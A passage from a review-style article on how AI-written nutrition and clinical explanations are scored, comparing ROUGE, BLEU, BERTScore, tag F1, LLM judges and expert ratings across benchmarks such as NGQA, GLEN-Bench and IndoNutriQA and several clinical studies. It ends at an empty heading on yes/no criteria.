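The fixed template lets a program compare the tags in an answer directly with those in the reference. Tag F1 is twice the number of shared tags divided by the total number of tags in the answer and the reference. Zhang and colleagues print some of the models' answers in full, and the table below shows hand-calculated scores for four of them using both methods.

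| Dish and person | Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-1 | Tag F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey with gravy; diabetes, low-salt and low-cholesterol diets | Yes: low carb, low sugar, low saturated fat, high protein | No: high sodium, high cholesterol | 0.48 | 0 |
| Custard pie; hypertension, diabetes, obesity, opioid misuse | No: high sodium, high cholesterol, low protein | No: low carb, low protein, high cholesterol | 0.86 | 0.67 |
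| Shepherd's pie; obesity, diabetes | Yes: low carb, low sugar | No: high sodium, low protein | 0.64 | 0 |
| Cheese pastry puffs; hypertension | No: high sodium | No: high sodium, high calorie, high saturated fat, high cholesterol | 0.62 | 0.40 |

The answer about shepherd's pie gives the wrong verdict, according to the answer key, and shares no tag with the reference. The answer about pastry puffs gives the right verdict and the right reason, then adds three other true facts about the food. ROUGE-1 is slightly higher for the shepherd's pie answer, whereas tag F1 is clearly higher for the pastry puffs answer.

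The custard pie answer has the highest ROUGE-1 in the table, but it leaves out sodium for a person with hypertension. It also gives low carbohydrate as a reason against the pie, although the benchmark counts that in the pie's favour for someone with diabetes. Tag scoring shows which nutrient is missing and which one doesn't belong.

Neither score is useful when the reference answer is doubtful. The person asking about turkey follows a low-salt diet, and the dish is high in sodium, yet the reference answer is "Yes", with no mention of salt. The model advised against the dish because of its sodium and cholesterol. A dietitian might well prefer that answer, but it gets a tag F1 of zero. The pastry puffs question has a similar problem. Saturated fat is a reasonable concern for someone with high blood pressure, but NGQA doesn't link the two, so the model loses points for mentioning it.

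There is a reasonable case for overlap scores under such a template. The opening words, "Yes, because the food is", make up five words, and each tag normally adds three. Suppose that the verdict is right and that the answer names m tags, including all k tags in the reference. Then:

ROUGE-1 = 2(5 + 3k) / (10 + 3k + 3m)

Tag F1 = 2k / (k + m)

ROUGE-1 and tag F1 both fall as the model adds irrelevant tags. With one tag in the reference and five in the answer, ROUGE-1 is 16/28, or 0.57, and tag F1 is 2/6, or 0.33. A developer who had only the sentences and a standard scoring program would therefore learn something about tag selection from ROUGE-1.

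However, the shared template keeps ROUGE-1 high. "No, because the food is high in sodium, high in cholesterol" differs from "Yes, because the food is low in carb, low in sugar" in its verdict and in every nutrient and level, yet the pair scores 0.55 on ROUGE-1 and zero on tag F1. A wrong verdict alone changes only one word, as in the earlier hand-scored example, so the verdict needs its own score alongside the tag score.

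NGQA's separate tag task has its own weakness on complex questions. The answer key mixes tags that favour the food with tags that count against it, so a model could list "low carb" and "high sodium" correctly without identifying the first as a benefit and the second as a drawback. Asking for separate lists of benefits and drawbacks would fix this.

Other nutrition tasks don't rely on reference wording. The questions in *KERL* (Mohbat and Zaki, 2025) ask for recipes with certain ingredients and within certain nutrient limits. The correct answers are the recipes that meet every condition, so a program can check a model's answers against the recipe database. This method works for evaluating food choices, but it doesn't evaluate the model's reasons for them.

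### GLEN-Bench: faithful rationales, scored by overlap

GLEN-Bench uses the same survey, food database and nutrient thresholds. It covers 104,244 people and 9,640 foods. Huang and colleagues added food prices, poverty and more health conditions, including kidney disease, anaemia and depression. Besides answering questions, models have to detect opioid misuse and recommend foods.

The links between conditions and tags have changed. Obesity now calls for high fibre as well as low calories, and diabetes for high fibre as well as low sugar and low carbohydrate. For the same dish and the same person with diabetes, an explanation that praises the dish's fibre would match this answer key but not NGQA's, because the two tables link diabetes to different tags.

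Some of the new links can hardly ever apply, so a model can rarely get credit for naming their tags. Kidney disease calls for low potassium and low phosphorus, but the threshold table sets the limit for "low" at 0 milligrams per 100 grams for both, which practically no dish meets. Hyperuricemia (too much uric acid in the blood) calls for low purine, which isn't in the threshold table.

Huang and colleagues say the question-answering task assesses whether models produce "faithful, personalized rationales" instead of generic statements about nutrition. They score the tags by precision, recall and F1, and the rationales by ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore. As explained earlier, these text scores don't measure model faithfulness, and they don't test whether a rationale would change for a different person. The introduction to the task also mentions affordability, but the template lists only nutrition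 tags. The model has to begin its rationale with "Yes" or "No", but the published results don't score this verdict separately, so they don't show how often the advice was right.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, warning that models can write fluent rationales that the evidence doesn't support. They suggest that future work check whether explanations cite the retrieved evidence and whether the rationale agrees with the predicted tags. The second check needs no new data because the models already produce both outputs.

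With plain prompting, LLaMA3 has a BERTScore of 0.94 but a tag precision of 0.32, which means its output has about two irrelevant tags for every relevant one. Across all 18 combinations of model and method, BERTScore stays between 0.919 and 0.959.

The methods differ mainly in how they prepare the facts for the model. CoT-BAG prompts the model to build a graph of the facts first. ToT and GoT organise intermediate thoughts as a tree and a graph, respectively. KAPING, KAR, ToG and G-retriever retrieve a selection of facts, and G-retriever balances relevance against brevity.

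| Method | LLaMA3 tag F1 | LLaMA3 ROUGE-1 | GPT-4 tag F1 | GPT-4 ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.486 | 0.609 | 0.470 | 0.608 |
| CoT-Zero | 0.488 | 0.612 | 0.473 | 0.623 |
| CoT-BAG | 0.529 | 0.674 | 0.486 | 0.531 |
| ToT | 0.479 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.665 |
| GoT | 0.471 | 0.612 | 0.471 | 0.626 |
| KAPING | 0.480 | 0.593 | 0.466 | 0.591 |
| KAR | 0.510 | 0.625 | 0.495 | 0.612 |
| ToG | 0.512 | 0.736 | 0.422 | 0.600 |
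| G-retriever | 0.572 | 0.649 | 0.492 | 0.683 |

With LLaMA3, G-retriever selects tags best, but a developer who chose the method with the highest ROUGE-1 score would pick ToG, which ranks third on tags.

Huang and colleagues don't report how well the two rankings agree, so the correlations here are new calculations from their table. For LLaMA3, the squared rank differences between tag F1 and ROUGE-1 sum to 46, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1 − 276/720, or 0.62. For GPT-4, the sum is 98 and the correlation is 0.18. The correlations between tag F1 and BERTScore are further apart, at about 0.80 for LLaMA3 and 0.10 for GPT-4.

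Nine methods are too few for firm conclusions. A correlation over nine items has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, and a single method can change it considerably. For example, CoT-BAG with GPT-4 ranks third on tags and last on ROUGE-1, and excluding it raises the GPT-4 correlation from 0.18 to 0.40. Also, as in NGQA, the tags and explanations are separate outputs, so a low correlation could partly mean that a method works well for one prompt and badly for the other.

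The same calculation for NGQA, with five methods per cell, gives a similarly mixed picture:

| Model | Sparse | Standard | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

For GPT-4o-mini, ROUGE-1 and tag F1 rank the methods in the same order on sparse and standard questions. This is the best evidence in either benchmark that overlap can track tag selection, but the agreement doesn't hold for the other two models. One of the low correlations may come from a copying error, because Zhang and colleagues print identical text scores for Llama-3.1-70B with CoT-BAG on sparse and standard questions. Without that method, the model's correlation on standard questions would be 0.8.

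None of the three correlations is positive on complex questions, probably because the answer keys for the two tasks differ. The key for the tag task includes tags for and against the verdict, but the reference explanations that Zhang and colleagues print for complex questions list only the tags that support it. A model that names every relevant tag therefore does well on the tag task but loses points on its explanation.

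Small differences in these scores are also easy to misread. Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 gets higher ROUGE and BERTScore than LLaMA3 when both use the same retrieval method. In their table, however, LLaMA3 has the higher BERTScore with all four retrieval methods and the higher ROUGE-1 with three of them. For G-retriever, the gap in BERTScore is 0.0007. The table has no confidence intervals, so it is hard to say whether a difference of that size is meaningful.

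### IndoNutriQA: free prose about real patients

When answers follow a template, every model uses nearly the same words, so the problem of paraphrase doesn't show up. *IndoNutriQA* (Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to professional writing. It has 911 question-answer pairs from 120 Indonesian clinical-nutrition reports, which dietetic interns wrote during hospital placements. The patients are mostly young children, and respiratory illness is the largest category.

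Each report comes with the same eight questions, which cover screening for malnutrition, nutritional status, abnormal laboratory values, the nutrition diagnosis, and the goals, principles, requirements and guidelines of the diet. The diagnosis must follow a professional format that states the problem, its cause, and the signs and symptoms. The questions come from a dietitian's work, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well a model explains a verdict to a patient, but the answers contain clinical reasoning in ordinary sentences.

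Three nutritionists wrote the reference answers, with one author per answer, so each reference gives only one of many acceptable wordings. The median answer is 30 words long, and only 8.7% of the answers occur word for word in the passage given to the model. When expert raters checked 50 answers, they considered 6% to 10% of the references incorrect or contestable.

Fatyanosa and colleagues tested the systems on 137 questions. They report word F1 (which resembles ROUGE-1), BERTScore and grades from GPT-4o-mini, which acted as an LLM judge and rated factuality from 1 to 5. The judge is fallible, but on the 50 answers its factuality grades agreed with the experts' almost as well as two of the experts agreed with each other. In this selection of systems, "examples" are worked answers included in the prompt:

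| System | Examples | Word F1 | BERTScore | Judged factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndoBERT, best version (extracts text) | none | 36.3 | 45.9 | 3.14 |
| mT5 (writes text) | none | 7.8 | 79.1 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | none | 36.1 | 88.1 | 4.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 43.1 | 89.4 | 4.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 37.8 | 88.3 | 3.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 55.6 | 91.1 | 3.95 |
| Sahabat-AI (adapted for Indonesian) | none | 26.8 | 85.9 | 4.05 |
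| Sahabat-AI (adapted for Indonesian) | 5 | 43.3 | 90.0 | 3.54 |

mT5, an older multilingual model from Google, shows how little a BERTScore can mean. Its average factuality is 1.08, almost the lowest grade possible, yet its BERTScore is 79. Fatyanosa and colleagues attribute this to generic words that find similar words in the reference. Word F1 does better in this case, because it puts mT5 last among all the systems that the judge graded.

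The best version of IndoBERT, which copies passages from the report, scores much lower than mT5 on BERTScore but much higher on judged factuality. It often returns empty or malformed text, which sharply lowers its BERTScore. The same failure may explain some of its advantage in factuality, since an empty answer contains no false statements.

When Sahabat-AI, a modern language model, is given five examples, its word F1 rises from 26.8 to 43.3 and its BERTScore from 85.9 to 90.0, but its judged factuality falls from 4.05 to 3.54. Fatyanosa and colleagues think examples mainly teach a model the expected style of answer. That would explain the pattern, because overlap scores can rise when the style matches better, even if the content doesn't improve.

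A second judge's grades make the drop less certain. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same answers, Sahabat-AI's factuality fell only from 3.94 to 3.74, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Sahabat-AI was also atypical. Examples raised word F1 for all eight language models, by 7 to 18 points, and GPT-4o-mini's factuality grades rose for six of them. But the size of the gain in word F1 was a poor guide to the gain in factuality. Llama-3.1-8B gained almost 18 points of word F1 and only 0.01 in factuality, while GPT-4o-mini's own answers gained 7 points and 0.17.

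Standard text processing can also remove information that matters in nutrition. The program that Fatyanosa and colleagues used to measure exact matches deletes the English articles "a", "an" and "the" before comparing texts. In Indonesian, this turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin". Of the 911 reference answers, 67 contain "a" as a separate word. The effect on word F1 is tiny, but an exact match does not guarantee that the answer names the right vitamin.

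The eight language models, each tested with and without examples, give 16 sets of results. Across these, the Spearman correlation between word F1 and factuality is about 0.28 when GPT-4o-mini grades factuality and about 0.58 when Claude Haiku 4.5 does. (These correlations are also new calculations from the published tables.) Word overlap therefore looks like a weak or moderately good guide to factuality, depending on which model grades it.

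## Do the scores agree with clinicians?

A direct way to test a metric is to compare its scores with clinicians' ratings of the same texts. Researchers have done this mainly with medical text other than nutrition advice. The agreement they found ranges from almost none to moderate, depending on the kind of text and what the clinicians judged.

### Answers about rare diseases

Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied the task closest to personal health advice. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, they collected 25 common patient questions about complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of four rare diseases, and had seven language models answer them. Three specialist physicians rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. Their ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.85, where 1 means perfect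 agreement.

GPT-4's answers had the highest average rating, 4.77, so Zhao and colleagues used them as the references and scored the other 150 answers against them. Besides the three metrics already described, they tested METEOR, which matches single words, including synonyms and different forms of the same word. They also used GPT-4 as an LLM judge and gave it the reference for each answer.

| Score | Spearman correlation with physicians | Pairs of answers in the physicians' order |
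|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.24 | 58% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.33 | 61% |
| BLEU | 0.36 | 62% |
| BERTScore | 0.41 | 64% |
| GPT-4 judge | 0.76 | 78% |

The last column estimates how often a score would put two randomly chosen answers in the same order as the physicians did. It is a new calculation that assumes roughly normal distributions. Guessing would match the physicians' order 50% of the time, so BERTScore is only about halfway between guessing and the judge.

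The differences between the four metrics may be due to chance. With 150 answers, the 95% confidence interval for BERTScore runs from about 0.26 to 0.53, which includes the results for BLEU and ROUGE-L. The judge's lead is too large to explain by chance.

The low correlations suggest a problem with the metrics' premises that good answers resemble the reference and bad ones don't. Poor agreement among the raters can't explain the correlations, the answers ranged from very poor to very good, and the references were mostly accurate. The GPT-4 judge read the same references and agreed much more closely with the physicians, so the references contained useful information that the metrics didn't capture. GPT-4 might have favoured answers that agreed with its own, but it still reached 0.66 or 0.69 without any reference (the article gives both figures).

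As in translation, the metrics did better at ranking whole systems. Zhao and colleagues publish average scores for the six remaining models. Of the 15 possible pairs of models, ROUGE-L ranks 11 in the same order as the physicians, METEOR 9 and the GPT-4 judge 14. But METEOR scores DeepSeek-R1-8B, which the physicians considered the least accurate, above Mistral-7B, which they ranked second.

### Diagnoses, summaries and scan descriptions

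Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024) found even weaker agreement in an earlier study, *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*. They gave GPT-3.5 parts of 186 hospital progress notes and asked it for likely diagnoses. The reference answers were the diagnoses in the physicians' own plans, which the model did not see. Physicians and other medical professionals rated the model's diagnoses for plausibility, detail and omissions.

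ROUGE-L had a Spearman correlation of 0.11 with these ratings. The best of the ten metrics, at 0.185, was a version of BERTScore that uses SapBERT, a model trained on a large medical vocabulary. Such training helps a metric match synonyms such as "hypertension" and "high blood pressure". Two other metrics with medical training did worse than ROUGE-L. A version of BERTScore trained on research abstracts reached only 0.02, and a version of BLEURT trained on clinical notes had a correlation of −0.18, which means it tended to give higher scores to answers with lower ratings.

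The raters separately graded the 828 sentences in which GPT-3.5 explained its diagnoses. Croxford and colleagues left these grades out of the comparison with the metrics because they had no reference texts for the reasoning. Some benchmarks do include reference explanations. *Towards building multilingual language model for medicine* (2024) scores models' written rationales by ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1. On the English questions, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 had a ROUGE-1 of 44.7, compared with 36.2 for GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. The higher score could reflect better reasoning or closer imitation of the reference style.

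Agreement also depends on what the experts are judging. Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, had six small open models summarise 30 patients' records for a radiologist about to interpret an abdominal scan. Physicians wrote the reference summaries. Eighteen experts, working in small groups, rated the 180 model summaries on six criteria. BERTScore's correlation with their ratings was 0.57 for relevance but only 0.23 for hallucinations, meaning statements the record did not support.

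The yes-or-no form of the hallucination rating explains only part of the difference. Experts marked about 29% of the summaries as containing a hallucination. With that split, even a perfect metric could reach a Spearman correlation of only about 0.78, but 0.23 is far below that. One summary gave a patient's temperature as 39.0 °C instead of 36.6 °C, and a one-number error like this hardly affects a similarity score.

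A single score also can't show which quality is lacking. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports that experts rated the summaries an average of 4.4 out of 5 for grammar and terminology but 3.26 for completeness.

*PETAR* (Maqbool, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied much shorter texts, each describing one lesion on a PET scan. Five nuclear medicine physicians compared 116 pairs of descriptions, one from the original report and one from a model, without knowing which was which. They rated anatomical accuracy, interpretation and clinical usefulness. BERTScore and ROUGE correlated moderately with their ratings (0.51 and 0.47), but BLEU correlated only weakly (0.21). GREEN, which uses a language model to find clinically significant errors, had the highest correlation,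 at 0.59.

These figures may make the overlap metrics look better than they are, because Maqbool and colleagues told the physicians to disregard errors in measurements such as lesion size. The physicians also preferred the model's description to the reference in 15 of the 116 cases and rated the two as equal in another 54. In those 15 cases, a text-overlap metric would still have scored the model's description by its similarity to the text the physicians liked less.

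| Study | Text | What experts judged | BLEU | ROUGE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croxford and colleagues | Diagnoses | Accuracy | not tested | 0.11 | 0.19 (SapBERT) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Answers to patients | Accuracy | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Vasilev and colleagues | Record summaries | Relevance | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Vasilev and colleagues | Record summaries | Hallucinations | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
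| Maqbool and colleagues | PET lesion descriptions | Accuracy and usefulness | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

*MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests by Bedi and colleagues, reports ROUGE and BERTScore only as secondary metrics because they align with clinical judgement only to a limited extent. Its main scores for open-ended answers come from a jury of language models, which Bedi and colleagues checked against ratings from 20 clinicians.

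### Dangerous errors that score well

A correlation doesn't show how a metric scores the errors that matter most. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, tested this with 400 pairs of chest X-ray texts. In each pair, a language model had changed one aspect of the original, such as the location or size of a finding. Half the changes were clinically significant and half were harmless, and experienced clinicians checked them all.

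| Metric | Average score after a dangerous change | Average score after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |

All three overlap metrics gave higher scores to the dangerous versions than to the harmless ones. In one dangerous version, the "3-cm" in "Irregularly marginated 3-cm mass in the lingula" (part of the left lung) became "8-cm". Six of the seven words are unchanged, so ROUGE-1 is 0.86. In a harmless version, "New left retrocardiac opacity" became "New opacity behind the heart on the left side". The meaning is the same, but ROUGE-1 is only 0.46.

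The test's design exaggerates the gap. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding report in the dangerous pairs but often removed it from the harmless ones, so the dangerous pairs shared more text. The averages therefore don't show how often a metric would score a dangerous version of a report above a harmless one of the same length, though they do show that a BERTScore of 97 doesn't guarantee safety.

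Li and colleagues also question the expert ratings that researchers use to validate metrics. In an older set of X-ray reports, six radiologists counted each type of error. For clinically significant errors, the average correlation between two radiologists ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the type of error and the set of reports. A metric with a correlation of 0.5 might therefore be nearly as good as a second radiologist in one study but far worse than a second physician in another, such as the study of rare diseases.

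### Dental scan reports, where overlap does better

The best results for overlap metrics come from dentistry. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD*, Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a model that drafts reports on cone-beam CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-rays of the teeth and jaws. They compared its drafts with reports that trainee, intermediate and senior radiologists wrote without it, and in a separate comparison they used drafts that radiologists had edited. Radiologists and clinicians from four dental specialties evaluated the reports.

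The published correlations are negative because evaluators ranked the best report 1, and lower quality scores were also better. If better reports have higher BLEU scores, BLEU therefore correlates negatively with these ranks and quality scores. A correlation of −0.56 on these scales is as strong as +0.56 on a scale where higher is better.

| What evaluators recorded | Size of correlation with BLEU and ROUGE-L |
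|---|---|
| Clinicians: order of preference | 0.53 to 0.56 |
| Clinicians: clinical usefulness | 0.48 to 0.49 |
| Clinicians: medical safety | 0.45 to 0.48 |
| Clinicians: factual consistency | 0.43 to 0.45 |
| Radiologists: number of omissions | 0.45 to 0.48 |
| Radiologists: order of preference | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| Radiologists: number of incorrect statements | 0.32 to 0.36 |

These are respectable figures for such simple metrics. By the same conversion as before, a correlation of 0.56 means that the metric would put about 70% of pairs in the same order as the clinicians did. Wu and colleagues conclude that BLEU and ROUGE-L are useful quick proxies for preference and completeness, but that experts still have to assess safety and correctness.

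The kind of text probably explains much of this success. A scan report has fixed sections and standard terms, and the scan largely determines its content. Two competent radiologists will therefore use many of the same words, and a report that leaves out a cyst will lack the words that describe it. Incorrect statements are harder to detect because an error such as a wrong tooth number changes only one word. This fits the finding that correlations were stronger for omissions than for incorrect statements.

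Open advice has no such constraints. One good reply to a person with diabetes might explain how much sugar a dessert contains, another might suggest a smaller portion, and a third might recommend fruit instead. Typical scores reflect this difference. Senior radiologists' reports averaged a ROUGE-L of 0.54 against the dental references. In the rare-disease study, the best of the six models averaged only 0.23, although physicians rated its answers fairly good, at 3.53 out of 5.

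The range of experience among the report writers probably also raised the correlation. Trainees' reports had an average BLEU-4 of 0.07 and senior radiologists' reports 0.36, and the evaluators also preferred the senior reports. A metric can correlate well with evaluators' judgments by separating beginners from experts, even if it is poor at comparing two reports of similar quality.

BLEU-4 was a poor proxy for clinical usefulness when the model's drafts were compared with the intermediate radiologists' reports. The drafts had a higher BLEU-4 (0.30 against 0.23), but radiologists rated them less useful (2.91 against 2.42, where lower is better). Wu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the template wording, which raises similarity without making the findings correct.

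### References that contain what the model could not know

A reference written by a competent physician can still be a poor standard if the physician had more information than the model received. When a patient leaves hospital, a physician writes a discharge summary that describes the stay and gives instructions for what comes next. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) compared such summaries for 200 admissions with the earlier notes that models received as input.

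A language model split each summary into single facts and checked whether the notes supported each one. It found support for only 6,301 of the 33,522 facts (18.8%) in the physicians' summaries, compared with 65.4% of the facts in the summaries by Llama-3.3-70B. With the physicians' summaries as the reference, a model that reported every supported fact in them and nothing else would still miss more than 80% of their facts.

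Facts without identified support may still be correct. A physician may have decided on a new medicine on the last day or learned something by talking to the patient. The models also received no structured laboratory results or medication orders, which might have supported some of the facts. Missing notes don't explain the low figure. For 86 admissions, the notes were too long and the models received only the earliest ones, but the share was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 admissions with complete notes.

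Dua and colleagues then measured how far the two summaries agreed, separately for supported and unsupported facts. Their measure is the number of matching facts divided by the number of different facts in the two summaries together. For Llama-3.3-70B, 2,091 supported facts from the references appeared in the model's summaries, and 3,240 of the model's 6,814 supported facts appeared in the references. The average of the two match counts is 2,665.5, so agreement on supported facts is:

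2,665.5 / (6,301 + 6,814 − 2,665.5) = 0.26

The same calculation for unsupported facts gives only 0.02.

A good metric for summarising the notes should be higher when the model and the physician agree on supported facts. Across the 200 admissions, ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.10 with that agreement, but 0.49 with agreement on unsupported facts. For BLEU-4, the figures were 0.04 and 0.43. Both metrics showed the same pattern for three other models, while BERTScore was less consistent. ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 probably correlate more with agreement on unsupported facts because those facts make up most of the reference and so supply most of the words to match.

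The checks behind these figures look fairly reliable. Clinicians agreed with 19 of 20 decisions about whether the notes supported a fact, and a second language model agreed with 88% of the decisions in a larger sample.

Nutrition references can have the same problem. A dietitian who has talked to someone might write, "This is too much sugar for you in the evening, because you usually skip lunch." A model given only a list of diagnoses and nutrients could not know about the skipped lunches. It would lose points for leaving them out, and might gain points by guessing. Before scoring, a developer should therefore check which statements in each reference follow from the information the model receives.

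### What overlap can still do

Overlap metrics are still useful for alerting developers that something has changed. Suppose a team runs the same 500 questions after every update to a nutrition assistant. If the average ROUGE-L suddenly falls by a third, the assistant may be cutting its answers short, replying in the wrong language or returning nothing, so somebody should read the answers. A stable average is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a change from 3 cm to 8 cm in one answer would hardly affect it.

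They can also compare close variants of one system, such as two ways of retrieving food data for the same model and prompt. If both variants write in the same style, differences in their scores are more likely to come from the content, as in the imaging experiment by Fu and colleagues. This no longer holds if one variant also writes in a different style, as the models in IndoNutriQA probably did once their prompts included worked answers.

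Low cost is a weaker reason to use overlap metrics than it used to be. Zhao and colleagues' GPT-4 judge graded each answer in under two seconds for less than one US cent, or about $8 per 1,000 answers. Overlap metrics also need a reference answer for every question, and paying experts to write these can cost far more than the judge.

Overlap metrics still have an advantage when privacy rules prevent a hospital from sending records to an outside company. Vasilev and colleagues ran their judges on two consumer graphics cards, where each summary took 85 to 200 seconds. BERTScore's correlation with the experts was slightly higher than the stronger judge's on relevance (Pearson 0.61 against 0.59) and clearly higher on coherence (0.41 against 0.22). *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* notes that a judge's agreement with experts may also vary with the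 task, model, prompt and criteria. A hospital therefore can't assume that a judge that worked elsewhere will work on its own records.

Vasilev and colleagues suggest combining metrics and judges for a first evaluation that points experts to possible problems. The correlations allow a rough estimate of how well this would work. Suppose experts have time to read only a fifth of the answers and choose those with the lowest BERTScore. With the correlation of 0.41 from the rare-disease study, and again assuming normal distributions, they would find about 39% of the least accurate fifth, compared with 20% if they chose at random and about 62% if they used the GPT-4 judge's scores. With BERTScore, about three in five of the least accurate answers would therefore still reach patients without an expert reading them.

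## Grading by experts, rubrics and LLM judges

A dietitian can judge an explanation without comparing its wording with a reference. Researchers usually collect these judgements in one of three forms: a rating on a scale, a blind comparison of two answers, or a list of yes/no criteria. The form affects how closely experts agree and what their grades can show. It also affects automatic grading, because a language model judge usually works from the same scales and criteria.

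### Rating scales

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NutriOrion*, used rating scales for nutrition plans written for stroke survivors, many of whom also had hypertension or diabetes. In their system, ten GPT-4o-mini agents each handle part of the task, such as medication or diet. Two registered dietitians graded plans from this system and 12 others without knowing which system had written them. They used four items from NCP-QUEST, a validated tool for assessing the notes that dietitians write, and gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each:

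- **Diagnosis:** the plan identifies the person's nutritional problems and puts the most urgent one first.
- **Intervention:** the recommended actions are appropriate and use standard terms such as "continue", "replace" and "add".
- **Link:** the actions address the cause or the signs of the diagnosed problem.
- **Specificity:** the plan names foods, such as grilled salmon, instead of categories, such as healthy protein.

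The link item comes closest to grading an explanation. Suppose the diagnosis in a plan for our person with hypertension and diabetes is too much sugar, mostly from desserts. "Replace the dessert with berries" addresses the cause. "Replace your bread with a low-salt loaf" may be good advice for the person's blood pressure, but it is unrelated to the diagnosis.

NutriOrion's plans scored 7.5 out of 8, Claude Sonnet 4's 7.0 and GPT-4.1's 6.5, and the dietitians agreed well (kappa 0.82). NutriOrion's half-point lead over Claude comes entirely from the link item and may reflect one extra point from one dietitian. Every published item score is a multiple of 0.5, as would happen if two dietitians each gave one whole-number grade per system. Wu and colleagues do not state how many plans the dietitians graded for these scores.

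Expert grades, like overlap scores, can depend on format. One variant of the system scored zero for intervention, link and specificity because its plans lacked the required structure, although about 86% of its recommendations named specific foods. A high total also reflects only the qualities that the items measure. None of the four items covers drug interactions, and 9 of 26 NutriOrion plans for people taking warfarin, a blood thinner, recommended foods that conflict with the drug, typically green vegetables rich in vitamin K.

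The same dietitians then completed a longer survey on 30 NutriOrion plans. On 5-point scales, the plans averaged 4.69 for alignment with guidelines but 3.87 for overall quality, partly because they had no recipes or cooking advice. The dietitians would have signed off on the plan in about 64% of their ratings. Their counts of safety problems matched only 8% of the time. One dietitian counted salt and soy sauce as two problems, while the other counted the salty dish as one. Wu and colleagues report that the two largely agreed on whether a plan had any safety problem, so the counts differed mostly because the survey didn't define what counted as one problem.

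Rating scales also work badly when different people rate the things being compared. Ayres, Nadery and Henfridsson (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-generated versus registered dietitian-authored nutrition responses*, took 100 questions that dietitians had answered on public websites and put them to ChatGPT-4o. Eight other dietitians rated the answers without knowing who had written them:

| | ChatGPT-4o | Dietitians |
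|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 2.56 |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 4.62 | 3.21 |
| Overall (out of 100) | 91.1 | 66.8 |
| Answers with a quality rating of 4 or more | 96% | 3% |

These gaps are striking, but four of the raters saw only ChatGPT's answers and the other four saw only the dietitians' answers. If the second group was stricter, that would lower the dietitians' scores, and there is no way to separate this effect from a real difference in quality in the data. Raters can differ a lot in strictness: when Fatyanosa and colleagues had three nutrition professionals rate the safety of the same answers, the most lenient gave an average of 4.66 out of 5 and the strictest 2.94. Averaging over four raters reduces such differences but doesn't remove them. Ayres and colleagues split the raters to limit fatigue, since 100 answers took about two hours, but they could have given each rater 50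 answers of each kind without adding work.

The quality scale also combined clinical accuracy with clarity, directness and usefulness, so a score of 3 could reflect a factual error or unclear writing. The ratings therefore indicate how good the answers seemed to dietitians overall, but not which set contained fewer errors.

### Blind comparisons

In a blind comparison, an expert judges two answers to the same question without knowing where either came from. Differences between questions therefore don't affect the comparison, and a strict expert is equally strict with both answers.

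In *DietGlance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model gave better dietary advice when it could look up passages in a nutrition library. Their system uses smart glasses to photograph meals, and the model then comments on the wearer's diet. Three experts read 33 pairs of suggestions, each with one version written with the library and one without, labelled A and B at random. The researchers hid the citations, which would have revealed which version used the library. The experts rated both versions from 1 to 5 instead of choosing one.

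| | With library | Without library | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.78 | 4.62 | 0.01 |
| Practicality | 4.25 | 4.09 | 0.06 |
| Relevance to the person's goals and profile | 4.23 | 4.21 | 0.87 |

Only the difference in accuracy, 0.16 points, was statistically significant. The study could detect such a small difference because it compared pairs of suggestions about the same person's meals. Access to the library made no measurable difference to personalisation. The experts thought some of the advice had become too complex, probably because the library contained many academic articles.

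Jiang and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.893 between the experts, which is the reliability of the average of all three experts' ratings. For a single expert, the standard formula gives 0.893/(3 − 2 × 0.893), or about 0.74, which is the reliability a developer should expect from hiring one dietitian.

When experts only choose the better of two answers, their choices don't show whether that answer is good enough. If a person with diabetes asks whether they can eat a dish that is one quarter sugar, and the answers are "Yes, it is low in salt" and "Yes, salt slows the absorption of sugar", a dietitian would probably prefer the first, but both would lead the person to eat the dish. Comparisons are best for choosing between two versions of a system, while deciding whether an answer is safe to send requires a fixed standard.

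### Yes/no criteria

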